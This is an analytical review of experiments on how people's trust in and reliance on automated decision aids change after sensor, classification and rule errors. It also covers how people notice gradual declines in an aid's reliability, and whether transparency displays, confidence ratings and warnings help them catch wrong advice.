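An operator who sees a wrong warning can blame the aid, its sensor, the people who designed it, or bad luck. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested how the cause affects trust. In the study, 44 students went on two simulated military missions behind a partner who used a sensor to avoid explosives. Half the students followed a human soldier, and half followed a four-legged robot that an experimenter secretly controlled.

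On each mission, the partner first avoided an explosive and later led the student close to one that went off. It then explained what had happened. On one mission it said that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. On the other it said that it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. Students rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity on scales from 1 to 5:

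| Explanation | What students rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion did similar damage on both missions, as expected, because the students did not yet know the cause. All three ratings rose once they learned that a weak sensor was responsible, though ability stayed well below its starting level. When they learned instead that the choice had been deliberate, only the ability rating rose, and benevolence fell further. The results were much the same for the human and the robot, which is further evidence against the idea that people hold machines to a different standard.

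Kox and colleagues had expected that citing the weak sensor would help ratings of ability less, since it meant admitting that the partner could not detect the explosive. Some students seem to have separated the partner from its equipment. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." On that view, the robot made a reasonable decision from bad data, even though the sensor was part of it.

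The wording may also have helped. The sensor explanation included an admission of failure, which could have worked as an apology, while the other explanation defended the decision. Every student got an explanation, so some of the recovery may be due to the passage of time, but time alone can't explain why benevolence rose on one mission and fell on the other.

The effect on reliance is unknown because the students had to follow their partner whatever they thought of it. They liked the partner less after the deliberate choice, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly.

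Blame also affected trust in the luggage experiment described above. When the researchers manipulated what people believed caused the aid's errors, the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* concludes that blaming outside factors helps people understand when an aid is more or less reliable. For instance, a screener who thinks the aid fails on cluttered bags can keep trusting it on other bags, while one who thinks the aid is just bad has no way to tell when to trust it.

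This benefit depends on the explanation being true. A screener who wrongly blames clutter will check the wrong bags.

### Predictions for data, classification and rule errors

The four explanations lead to different predictions about the three kinds of fault. These predictions are inferences, and no experiment has tested any row of the table across all three columns.

| Explanation | Data error | Classification error | Rule error |
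|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeability | Large loss of trust if the reading is impossible or erratic, small if it is plausible | Large if the operator can see the object, and usually larger for false alarms than for misses | Small until the operator learns what the right rule is |
| Ease | Small, unless the reading is absurd | Large if a person could classify the object at a glance | Large for a simple limit that the operator knows, small for a complicated formula |
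| Expectation | Large, if people expect machines to measure accurately | Smaller, if people expect some objects to be hard to classify | Large, if people expect machines to apply the right formula |
| Attribution | Small, if people blame the sensor and not the aid | Large, if people blame the aid's own judgement | Depends on whether people blame the aid, its designer or whoever set the rule |

Researchers have tested parts of this. The evidence on noticeability comes from comparisons of misses with false alarms, mostly within classification tasks. The evidence on ease is mixed and comes from target detection, diagrams and crop predictions. Tests of expectation have compared human advisers with machines, or aids with different track records. The expectation row also relies on guesses, so researchers would first have to measure what people expect from each step of an aid.

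The test of attribution is the most relevant, because a weak sensor is close to a data error and a preference for speed over safety is like a rule with the wrong weights. But the partner's choice only loosely resembles a rule error. The partner knew about the danger and accepted it, whereas an aid's rule may be wrong because of a typing mistake.

If the harbour aid uses 15 knots instead of 12 because a technician hit the wrong key, operators might forgive the mistake, much as the students forgave the weak sensor. If they learn instead that a manager raised the limit to keep traffic moving, they may conclude that the aid does not serve their interests, even though it misses the same ten tankers. The intention behind a fault would then matter more for trust than the step at which it occurred. Bisantz and Seong's experiment on stated causes doesn't settle whether it does.

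The explanations based on ease and expectation differ most clearly in what they predict for classification errors. Labelling a tanker as a cargo ship should damage trust a lot if operators judge the aid by what they find easy, but relatively little if they judge it by what they expect of machines. A sensor that is 3 knots out should show the opposite pattern, since nobody can judge a ship's speed that precisely by eye. An experimenter could test this by telling all participants about each error as it happens, so that both faults are equally noticeable.

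If the damage also depends on how noticeable an error is, much of the damage from a rule error should come late. An operator might work with the 15-knot limit for 20 days, miss ten tankers a day and lose no trust. On learning the correct limit, the operator could work out that the aid had been wrong about 200 ships. Trust might then collapse, or the operator might keep trusting the aid for speeds below 12 or above 15 knots, where it had always been right.

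## How do trust and reliance change after an error, and when the kind of error changes?

A single trust rating at the end of an experiment can't show when people lost trust, or whether they had begun to regain it. Some researchers therefore ask for a rating after every case and subtract the previous one:

trust adjustment on trial i = trust after trial i − trust after trial i − 1

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang and colleagues measured how 75 people's trust in an automated aid changed over 40 trials. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. On each trial they saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. The screen then showed whether that choice was right, and they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

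| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

An error lowered trust about three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. Trust also fell more when people gave up a right answer to follow the aid (5.0 points) than when they kept it (3.7 points), although the aid was equally wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias. But people chose whether to switch, so the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, such as how sure people were of their first choice.

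These figures give a rough break-even point. For someone who always picks the right picture and sticks with it, trust stays level when the gains and losses cancel out:

1.2 × r = 3.7 × (1 − r), so r ≈ 0.76

An aid that is right more than about 76% of the time should therefore gain trust, and a less reliable one should lose it. The average ratings after the last trial were 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. They rose with reliability, which at least fits the direction of the prediction.

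Trust can also fall below its starting level after errors. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, pedestrians rated the signals that an automated vehicle displays to people outside it. Their average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after valid signals, then fell to 4.04 after they had also experienced malfunctions.

### Is the first failure special?

Wickens and Xu (2002) argued that an aid's first failure reduces trust and reliance more than later ones do, and that the size of this effect depends largely on what people learn about the aid beforehand. Little evidence was available when Sanchez reviewed it in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (2006). One study supported the effect, and another, by Wickens's own group, did not.

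An experiment by Lee and Moray (1992) partly supports this. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in an automatic pump after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40. Sanchez adds that a fault lowered trust much more after a reliable period than after other faults, and that trust even began to rise during a long run of faults. This suggests that the effect of a fault depends on how much it contrasts with recent performance, and that people can get used to a persistent fault.

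Ordinary learning could also produce a first-failure effect. Yang and colleagues describe a model in which trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent a belief about a success rate. In a simple version, average trust is:

trust = s / (s + f)

Here s and f are running scores for successes and failures. Suppose s starts at 3 and f at 1, each success adds 1 to s, and each failure adds 3 to f. Ten successes raise trust from 75% to 93%, and the first failure cuts it to 76%. Ten more successes bring it back to 85%, and the second failure cuts it to 77%. The second drop is about half the size of the first, even though both failures add 3 to f.

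The picture experiment indirectly tests whether the first failure is especially harmful. The first failure was one of about four with the 90% reliable aid and one of twelve with the 70% reliable aid. If it did more harm than later ones, the average loss per failure should be larger with the better aid. Reliability had no significant effect on the size of the adjustments. But if the first failure caused a loss of 10 points and each later one a loss of 3, the averages would be 4.8 and 3.6, and participants varied too much for groups of this size to reveal such a difference reliably. Participants also knew that the aid was imperfect, which may have softened the effect of the first failure.

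### Early and late errors

Researchers disagree about whether an error does more harm early or late. In two experiments reported in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), people used a predictive algorithm that made one substantial error. An early error caused a large and lasting fall in reliance, while a late one caused a smaller, temporary fall. When people had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing made no significant difference. Perhaps people who can use part of a prediction have less reason to abandon the algorithm.

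Sanchez found that late errors harmed trust more than early ones. In his experiment, 60 younger adults (aged 18 to 24) and 60 older adults (65 to 75) spent an hour operating a simulated harvester. They had to keep a drifting square in place while an aid warned them about deer. Holding down the space bar let them look outside to check the aid, but blocked the other controls. The aid made 11 errors in 240 events, so it was 95.4% reliable. Ten of the errors came in the first half hour, in the second half hour or throughout the session, depending on the group.

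People who experienced the errors in the second half trusted the aid less at the end than either other group did. Recent errors may have affected trust more, or half an hour of perfect performance may have raised expectations. A single recent error can't fully explain the difference, because the group with errors throughout also saw an error two minutes before the end.

Older adults gave lower estimates of the aid's reliability when the errors came late, but younger adults' estimates did not vary with timing. However, in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, younger adults reduced their trust more than older adults did after a car's automation failed.

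Behaviour in the harvester didn't always match the trust ratings. Older adults who saw the errors in the first half rated the aid highly, but they showed no clear tendency to check its alarms less during the error-free second half. Early errors may therefore have had a lasting effect on their reliance that a trust rating would not show.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, also found that late errors harmed trust more, but only under some conditions. Each of 364 people played either a military operator or a social media moderator and viewed 14 images labelled by a simulated classifier. The classifier either made no errors or flagged one harmless image as dangerous. This false alarm was severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point. People rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point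 scale.

Average trust was 2.72 after a severe error at the end of a session and 3.35 after a mild one. Trust after severe late errors differed significantly from trust in other conditions only in the military setting. Freel and colleagues list significant differences from mild errors and error-free sessions, but they list none between severe late and severe early errors, the comparison that would test timing most directly. Across both levels of severity, trust averaged 3.01 after a late error and 3.11 after an early one. The effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047) in an analysis that left out the error-free groups.

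Part of the disagreement probably comes from when researchers measure the effect. The simple trust model can show this for two people who each see 19 successes and one failure:

| Trust after | Case 1 | Case 10 | Case 19 | Case 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on case 1 | 43% | 75% | 84% | 85% |
| Failure on case 20 | 80% | 93% | 96% | 85% |

Researchers who measure these people's trust after every case will conclude that the early failure does more harm, because it causes a bigger drop and keeps trust lower until the last case. If they measure trust only at the end, they will find no difference, unless people also give more weight to recent cases, which would make the late failure look worse. *When Algorithms Err* examined reliance after the error, while Sanchez and Freel and colleagues measured trust at the end, so their findings may be compatible.

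This explanation doesn't resolve every conflict. Freel and colleagues cite two robot studies, one in which failures at the end damaged trust the most and another in which severe errors at the beginning did.

### A new type of error after long exposure

For each participant, the harvester made ten errors of one type, either false alarms or misses, and then an eleventh of the other type. Participants had seen that other type only once before, during practice. Sanchez predicted that they would catch this error less often than the earlier ones.

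The prediction follows from the habits people had formed by then. Among younger adults whose aid made errors throughout the hour, those who got false alarms kept checking when an alarm sounded, but most had stopped looking outside when the aid was silent. They were therefore likely to hit a deer that the aid missed, because it stayed in view for only 15 seconds. Those who got misses kept looking outside when the aid was silent, but after about half an hour they began to accept alarms without checking. A false alarm could then lead to a collision, because steering away when there was no deer in the path also counted as one.

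Older adults took longer to form these habits. Those in the two groups responded differently to alarms only when the aid had worked perfectly for the first half hour. Because they adjusted more slowly, they spent more effort, but they may also have been better protected against an unfamiliar error.

Both types of error in the harvester concerned whether a warning was correct, so the experiment didn't test a change from wrong data to a wrong classification or rule. Similar habits could still cause problems after such a change. For example, a harbour operator who has spent months taking second speed readings because of a bad sensor may keep taking them after a technician fixes it. If the classifier then starts labelling tankers as cargo ships, those readings won't reveal the error.

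### Declines that people fail to notice

An aid can also get worse gradually. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify 216 images with advice from a simulated AI. Some people sorted geometric shapes, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 images. That chance fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks of 24, then returned to 90% for the last 72.

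The first decline, from 90% to 75%, had no substantial effect on ratings of trust or distrust. By the next rating, people had seen only one block at 75%, with about six errors instead of the usual two or three. They probably missed many of these errors, because they were not very good at the task themselves. Their average d′ without advice was 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct for someone with no bias.

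The ratings did change after the two worst blocks, but the article is inconsistent about the direction. Its abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell, while its results and discussion report the opposite. In *AI study shows*, a Paderborn University press release, Peters also explains that people trusted the AI less once its advice got worse. The signs of the published regression coefficients fit a rise in trust if higher numbers mean more trust. A fall seems more likely given Peters's explanation, but the ratings are weak evidence until the conflict is resolved.

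The results for performance are clearer. People's d′ was about 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. They seem to have kept using the advice much as before, both during the bad blocks and after it improved. An instruction to stay sceptical made little difference.

Most doctors did not report a larger decline in an AI's reliability in a randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them mentioned the decline without being prompted, and a direct question raised the share who reported it to just 37.5%.

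In the last block the AI was always wrong, so the physicians could answer correctly only by overriding it. They therefore rejected its advice in at least 58% of those cases, yet most did not report that the system had deteriorated. People can apparently disagree with an aid repeatedly without concluding that it has got worse. In the smartphone-inspection experiment described earlier, most people did report a decline, even though it was only 10 percentage points, but they had a button for reporting declines and so knew to watch for one.

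Some of the physicians formed their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, so the physicians' first judgements may also have been unreliable, and the AI's bad advice may not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

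Neely notes that the study tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that most real systems fail less abruptly. The results are initial evidence that doctors can overlook a severe malfunction, but they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

### One mistake or a broken aid?

An operator who notices an error has to decide whether it was a one-off or a sign that the aid has broken. Suppose a working aid is wrong in 5% of cases and a broken one in 50%, and the operator thinks there is a 1% chance that it is broken. Each error makes the odds of a breakdown ten times higher:

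- After one error, the chance that the aid is broken is about 9%.
- After two errors in a row, it is about 50%.
- After three in a row, it is about 91%.

The first error should be stronger evidence of a breakdown if working aids rarely make mistakes. If a working aid is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, a single error raises the chance that it has broken down from 1% to about 83%.

This may explain how farmers behaved in the harvester. Sanchez also tested 20 young men with experience of agricultural vehicles, and they checked alarms more often than younger adults without that experience. Most farmers who had experienced only misses kept checking alarms throughout the hour, although every alarm since practice ended had been right. Sanchez suggests that farmers are used to sturdy equipment that seldom errs unless it has a permanent fault, so they may have taken any error as a sign of lasting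 damage. They may also have been more aware of the consequences of a real collision. Their trust ratings were no lower than those of the inexperienced group.

The experiments differ in how long the fault lasted and in which kind of fault it most resembled:

| Study | How long the fault lasted | Nearest kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Occasional errors throughout | Classification error |
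| Lee and Moray | Single faults and a long run of faults | Equipment failure in a machine that acts by itself |
| Sanchez | Ten errors of one type, then one of the other | Classification error |
| *When Algorithms Err* | One substantial error | Unclear, since a wrong prediction could have any cause |
| Freel and colleagues | One error | Classification error |
| Peters and Scharlau | A temporary decline | Classification error |
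| Heart-sound study | A decline that worsened until the end | Classification error, perhaps with a data error in the last block |

None of these studies clearly tests a rule error, which can be permanent and still look like a series of isolated errors. If a wrong rule affects 2% of cases, the aid will give an average of 49 correct recommendations between errors. In the example with error rates of 5% and 50%, each correct recommendation nearly halves the odds that the aid is broken, so ten in a row would remove almost all the suspicion caused by an error. A sensor that fails outright can produce several wrong readings close together, which would quickly raise those odds.

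## Does showing the data, the categories or the reasoning help people catch each fault?

A display can expose a fault only if something on it conflicts with the aid's output. Suppose the harbour's sensor reads 3 knots low, so the aid gives no warning about a tanker doing 14 knots. A panel listing the aid's reasoning would show a speed of 11 knots, a ship type of tanker, a limit of 12 knots and no warning. These lines are consistent, so the panel gives the operator another reason to believe the wrong advice.

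The panel can't reveal the error because the speed it shows comes from the same faulty sensor. The operator needs a reading from a source that doesn't share the fault, such as the speed the ship broadcasts. Even then, if one source gives 11 knots and the other gives 14, the operator knows only that at least one of them is wrong. The operator needs a third source or some knowledge of the ship to decide which.

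To catch a classification error, the operator needs to see the evidence for the label. Someone who sees the camera image next to the words "cargo ship" can see that the ship is a tanker. A confidence score is weaker evidence, because it comes from the classifier that made the mistake.

To catch a rule error, the operator needs to see the aid's factors, weights and limits. The panel that was useless against the biased sensor would reveal the error in version (c) at once, because it would show a limit of 15 knots to an operator who knows the limit is 12. The independent source here is the operator's own knowledge, so a nurse who doesn't know how many points a fever should get could read the hospital aid's whole formula and find nothing wrong with it.

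### Checking the aid's arithmetic

A group at the University of Western Australia has tested displays of an aid's reasoning in a series of experiments. Students completed 120 to 200 missions, choosing between two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones or unmanned boats, after an aid recommended one. They compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and the screen showed how much each factor mattered. Conditions along the route, such as a thunderstorm, changed the scores, and a map and a list of alerts showed by how much.

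The method sections specify what made the advice wrong. The aid either left out a condition that affected a vehicle or added the wrong amount for it. In an invented mission where travel time matters most, a storm adds 14 minutes to Vehicle 1's trip, but the aid adds only 10:

Correct time: 30 + 14 = 44 minutes, so Vehicle 2 is faster at 42 minutes

Aid's time: 30 + 10 = 40 minutes, so the aid recommends Vehicle 1

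The map still shows the correct 14 minutes. This fault is closest to a rule error, because the aid miscalculates from correct data. But the mistake follows no fixed pattern across missions, and an omitted storm could also count as missing data.

With low transparency, the screen showed only how much importance the aid gave to each score. Medium transparency added the aid's final scores, such as 40 and 42 minutes. High transparency also showed how the aid had reached those scores, so a student could compare its 10 minutes for the storm with the 14 minutes on the map.

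Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 2023) had 193 people use an aid with medium or high transparency that was 65% or 90% reliable. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 2024) compared low and high transparency among 131 people using an aid that was 75% reliable, and gave half of them ratings of the aid's confidence.

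Two later articles changed how people received the information but kept the fault the same. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) removed the recommendation from half of the missions in an experiment with 142 people. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) let 73 people in one experiment and 88 in another decide when they wanted high transparency.

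| Comparison | Accepting right advice | Rejecting wrong advice | Time for a correct decision | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023: high against medium transparency | 94% against 88% | No significant difference | 13.5 against 18.0 seconds | No significant difference |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024: high against low transparency | 91% against 86% | 73% against 72%, not significant | 10.7 against 11.7 seconds | 2.60 against 2.41 |
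| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024: confidence ratings against none | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2025: no recommendation against a recommendation | No advice to accept; 85% of all choices right against 89% | No advice to reject | 17.4 against 16.1 seconds | No significant difference |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025: transparency on request against always high | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

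High transparency helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. Signal detection theory, with correct advice as the signal, helps to explain this. In the 2024 experiment, sensitivity (d′) was 1.81 with low transparency and 2.15 with high, so high transparency made it easier to tell correct advice from wrong. The criterion (c) also moved from −0.25 to −0.39, meaning people were more willing to agree with the aid. The theory predicts from these averages that people with low transparency would reject 74% of wrong advice. Better sensitivity alone would raise this to 80%, but the greater willingness to agree lowers it to 75%.

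Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments from their group and found that high transparency led people to accept correct advice more often, decide faster and trust the aid more. It did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice.

In the 2023 experiment, people with high transparency rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but only 65% from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the more reliable aid's reasoning less closely, perhaps because they expected it to be right. This is plausible, but nobody tracked where people looked, and the broader test of whether transparency changed the effect of reliability on rejection was not significant.

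To score a hit in that experiment, people had to accept the right vehicle and judge correctly whether the aid's figures were accurate, so the 94% doesn't measure acceptance of right advice alone. Some of the aid's miscalculations were too small to change its advice, and high transparency made them easier to see. Part of the gain may therefore come from people spotting these harmless mistakes rather than accepting right advice more often.

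### Confidence ratings, missing recommendations and requests for detail

In the 2024 experiment, advice marked "highly confident" was right 90% of the time, and advice marked "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time. Four in five wrong recommendations carried the lower rating. People rejected 74% of the wrong advice with the lower rating and 64% of the wrong advice with the higher one. But they also accepted less of the right advice when the rating was low, and their sensitivity to whether advice was right or wrong did not improve.

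Even the lower rating meant the advice was more likely right than wrong, so it was a reason to check the advice but not to reject it. People took longer over those missions, but they apparently didn't use the time well enough to separate right advice from wrong.

In the 2025 experiment, people were only slightly better at judging whether the aid's figures were accurate when it gave no recommendation. They were right in 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one, a statistically significant difference that hardly matters in practice. They chose the right vehicle 89% of the time with the recommendation, compared with 85% without it and 82.5% for the aid alone.

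The aid's figures improved people's choices only when the aid also made a recommendation, but this difference may be due to chance, because a direct test of whether the recommendation changed the benefit was not significant (p = 0.28). People trusted the aid more with high than with medium detail, whether or not it made a recommendation.

When people could ask for high transparency, they did so in 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other. Between a sixth and a quarter of them never asked. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but no more often when a wrong choice would cost them more money. A mission's apparent difficulty is a poor indicator of whether the aid has miscalculated, which may be one reason why letting people choose did not help them reject wrong advice.

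In all these experiments, the map showed the true conditions. If the map had been wrong too, the aid's calculation would have matched it, and high transparency would have made the mistake look correct. Short's noisy-weather experiment tested something similar, because its raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong.

### A steering aid with no specified fault

The results were less encouraging in a simulated ship-steering task. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave students an aid that recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course to avoid another ship. When the aid was wrong, it recommended the opposite of the best turn. The error didn't come from a faulty reading or calculation, so people had no particular step to check.

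In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules for avoiding collisions. They followed 72% of its turn recommendations, compared with 66% in an earlier study. They followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in the earlier study. The explanation may not have caused this apparent improvement in judgement, because the aid had changed too. The earlier aid did not take the collision rules into account. The 68% figure is also based on only four wrong recommendations per student.

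In the second experiment, half of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. They followed its turn recommendations 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the other students. They also followed wrong recommendations more often (61% compared with 51%), which is the opposite of what a safety measure should achieve. Neither difference was significant, and the ships passed at similar distances in the two groups.

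The confidence figures may have been too similar to be useful:

| Difficulty | Displayed confidence | Share of turn advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |

A student who believed the figures would think the aid was about 10 percentage points better on easy problems than on hard ones, when the real gap was 41 points. But Tatasciore and colleagues used accurate confidence ratings and found no overall benefit either, so poor calibration can't be the whole explanation.

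### Telling people how often the aid is right

A designer can also give people one figure for the aid's overall performance instead of a rating for each case. Which figure they choose matters, because a hit rate and a predictive value answer different questions. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, illustrate this with an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, then 10,000 bags would produce:

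| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bags with a threat | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 harmless bags | 495 | 9,405 |

The hit rate, 95 out of 100, is the chance of an alarm if a bag contains a threat. An officer who hears an alarm needs the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the bag contains a threat. Here it is 95 out of 590, or 16%. To calculate it from the hit rate, the officer has to know how common threats are and work through the table.

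Du and colleagues tested three kinds of figure with 60 people, who kept a drifting circle on target while an automated detector looked for threats in photographs. Checking the photographs meant leaving the circle. Each person used a weaker and a better detector. The figures for the weaker one were:

| What people knew | Value | Left silence unchecked | Total score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share of correct outputs | 74% | 47% | 10.6 |
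| Share of alarms and of silences that were right | 54% and 92% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Share of threats and of safe cases that the detector got right | 87% and 69% | 38% | 9.9 |

People who knew the predictive values relied most on the detector's silence. This was sensible, because a threat was present in only 2 of the 26 silences and a correct detection was worth at most 5 points. A check could therefore gain about 0.4 points on average, and it took time from the other task. Across both detectors, people given the hit and correct rejection rates had significantly lower total scores than the other two groups. Trust, compliance with alarms and detection accuracy did not differ significantly.

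The people given hit rates were at a further disadvantage because nobody told them how common threats were. But predictive values become outdated when threats become rarer. If only one bag in 1,000 contained a threat, the same airport scanner's alarms would be right about 2% of the time, and a sign on the machine that still showed 16% would be badly wrong.

These figures help people decide how often to check, but they can't show whether the aid is wrong in a particular case. An officer with 590 alarms still has to find the 95 real threats.

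### Warning people that the aid may be wrong

The fault in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* was a known classification error, because the simulated aid always mislabelled one kind of tissue sample. In the first of three experiments, 175 students received different descriptions of the same aid. While using it, they made these errors on the samples it mislabelled:

| What students read about the aid | Samples misclassified |
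|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |

The study's conclusion that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy has weak support, because the groups given those two messages did not differ significantly. The group that read about the 20% of errors did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the assisted task. The messages didn't seem to make students reject correct labels.

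In the second experiment, 198 people used a similar aid, and half of them first read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the mislabelled samples, compared with 30% for the others. But in the third experiment, with 243 people, the error rates of the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly while they used the aid. These are the two groups described earlier that did far worse with the aid than people working alone.

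The warning may have helped after the researchers switched the aid off. People who had not been warned still misclassified 24% of these samples, significantly more than the 6% misclassified by people who had never used the aid. Warned people misclassified 15%, which was not significantly different from either group.

The second and third experiments also gave some people an aid that labelled healthy samples as diseased (false positives) and others an aid that labelled diseased samples as healthy (false negatives). People followed the false positives slightly more often, but the difference was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.27 and p = 0.06). The participants had no medical training and faced no consequences for missing a disease, so doctors might respond differently.

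This null result is consistent with the finding that people catch false alarms more easily than misses. In the letter search by Matzen and colleagues, a miss left nothing on the screen to check, whereas here every sample had a label, and "negative" was as visible as "positive".

A general warning also doesn't show people where to look for errors. The people in these experiments might have done better with a message that the aid often mislabels samples with only slightly more dark cells than light ones, but the researchers did not test such a message.

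### Wrong explanations for right actions

An explanation can be wrong even when the data, the category, the rule and the action are all right. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied this with 232 people who watched videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car acts for its passengers instead of advising them, but its explanations work much as an aid's would. Each person saw nine scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing in fog, in three versions with identical, correct driving.

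One version of the explanation was accurate. Another named the right action but gave the wrong reason, as if a car slowing for a pedestrian announced that it was slowing for a red light. The third got both the action and the reason wrong.

Wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with the explanation and more inclined to take control. They also lowered people's confidence in the car's driving. These effects were stronger when the error was more serious and when people saw the situation as potentially more harmful.

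It may be reasonable to doubt a car that gives a wrong reason. If the same software steers the car and explains its actions, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic light could do something dangerous on the next street. But the car may still drive well if separate software writes the explanations. Participants could not tell which kind of car they were judging. They also saw each scenario three times, which made the errors easy to notice, and they rated their willingness to rely on the car without riding in it.

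People can check a car's explanation by looking at the road, but in other tasks they often have no such check. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts tended to accept an AI system's wrong explanations without noticing the errors. A wrong explanation could therefore reduce trust in a good aid if people can check the explanation, but help maintain trust in a bad aid if they can't.

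### Which remedies have researchers tested against a known fault?

Researchers have tested only some of these remedies against a specified fault:

| Remedy | What made the output wrong |
|---|---|
| Showing the aid's calculation, always or on request | The aid omitted or miscalculated a condition |
| Showing the aid's figures without a recommendation | The aid omitted or miscalculated a condition |
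| Confidence ratings for vehicle choices | The aid omitted or miscalculated a condition |
| Warnings about AI error | The aid always mislabelled one kind of sample |
| Concept displays for birds | The model usually detected the wrong features |
| Raw data with a snowfall forecast | The forecaster miscalculated, in one of two experiments |
| Explaining the steering aid's factors in advance | Unspecified |
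| Confidence ratings for steering | Unspecified |
| Figures for hits, alarms or overall accuracy | Misses and false alarms with no stated cause |

None of these experiments gave people a second, independent reading of a faulty input, so the support for that remedy comes from reasoning and from accidents. Even a second reading may not be enough. Before Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed, the crew had one and noticed the disagreement, but did not know which systems depended on the wrong altimeter.

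Even the experiments with a known fault don't test whether a display has to match the fault to help, because the researchers varied the display and kept the fault the same. A direct test could show harbour operators a second speed reading, a camera image or the aid's speed limit, and combine each display with a wrong speed, a wrong ship type or a wrong limit. If the match matters, operators should catch far more errors in the three matching combinations than in the other six. In some of those six, they might catch fewer errors than with no extra display, because a second speed reading that agrees with the aid could reassure an operator about a tanker that the aid has labelled as a cargo ship.
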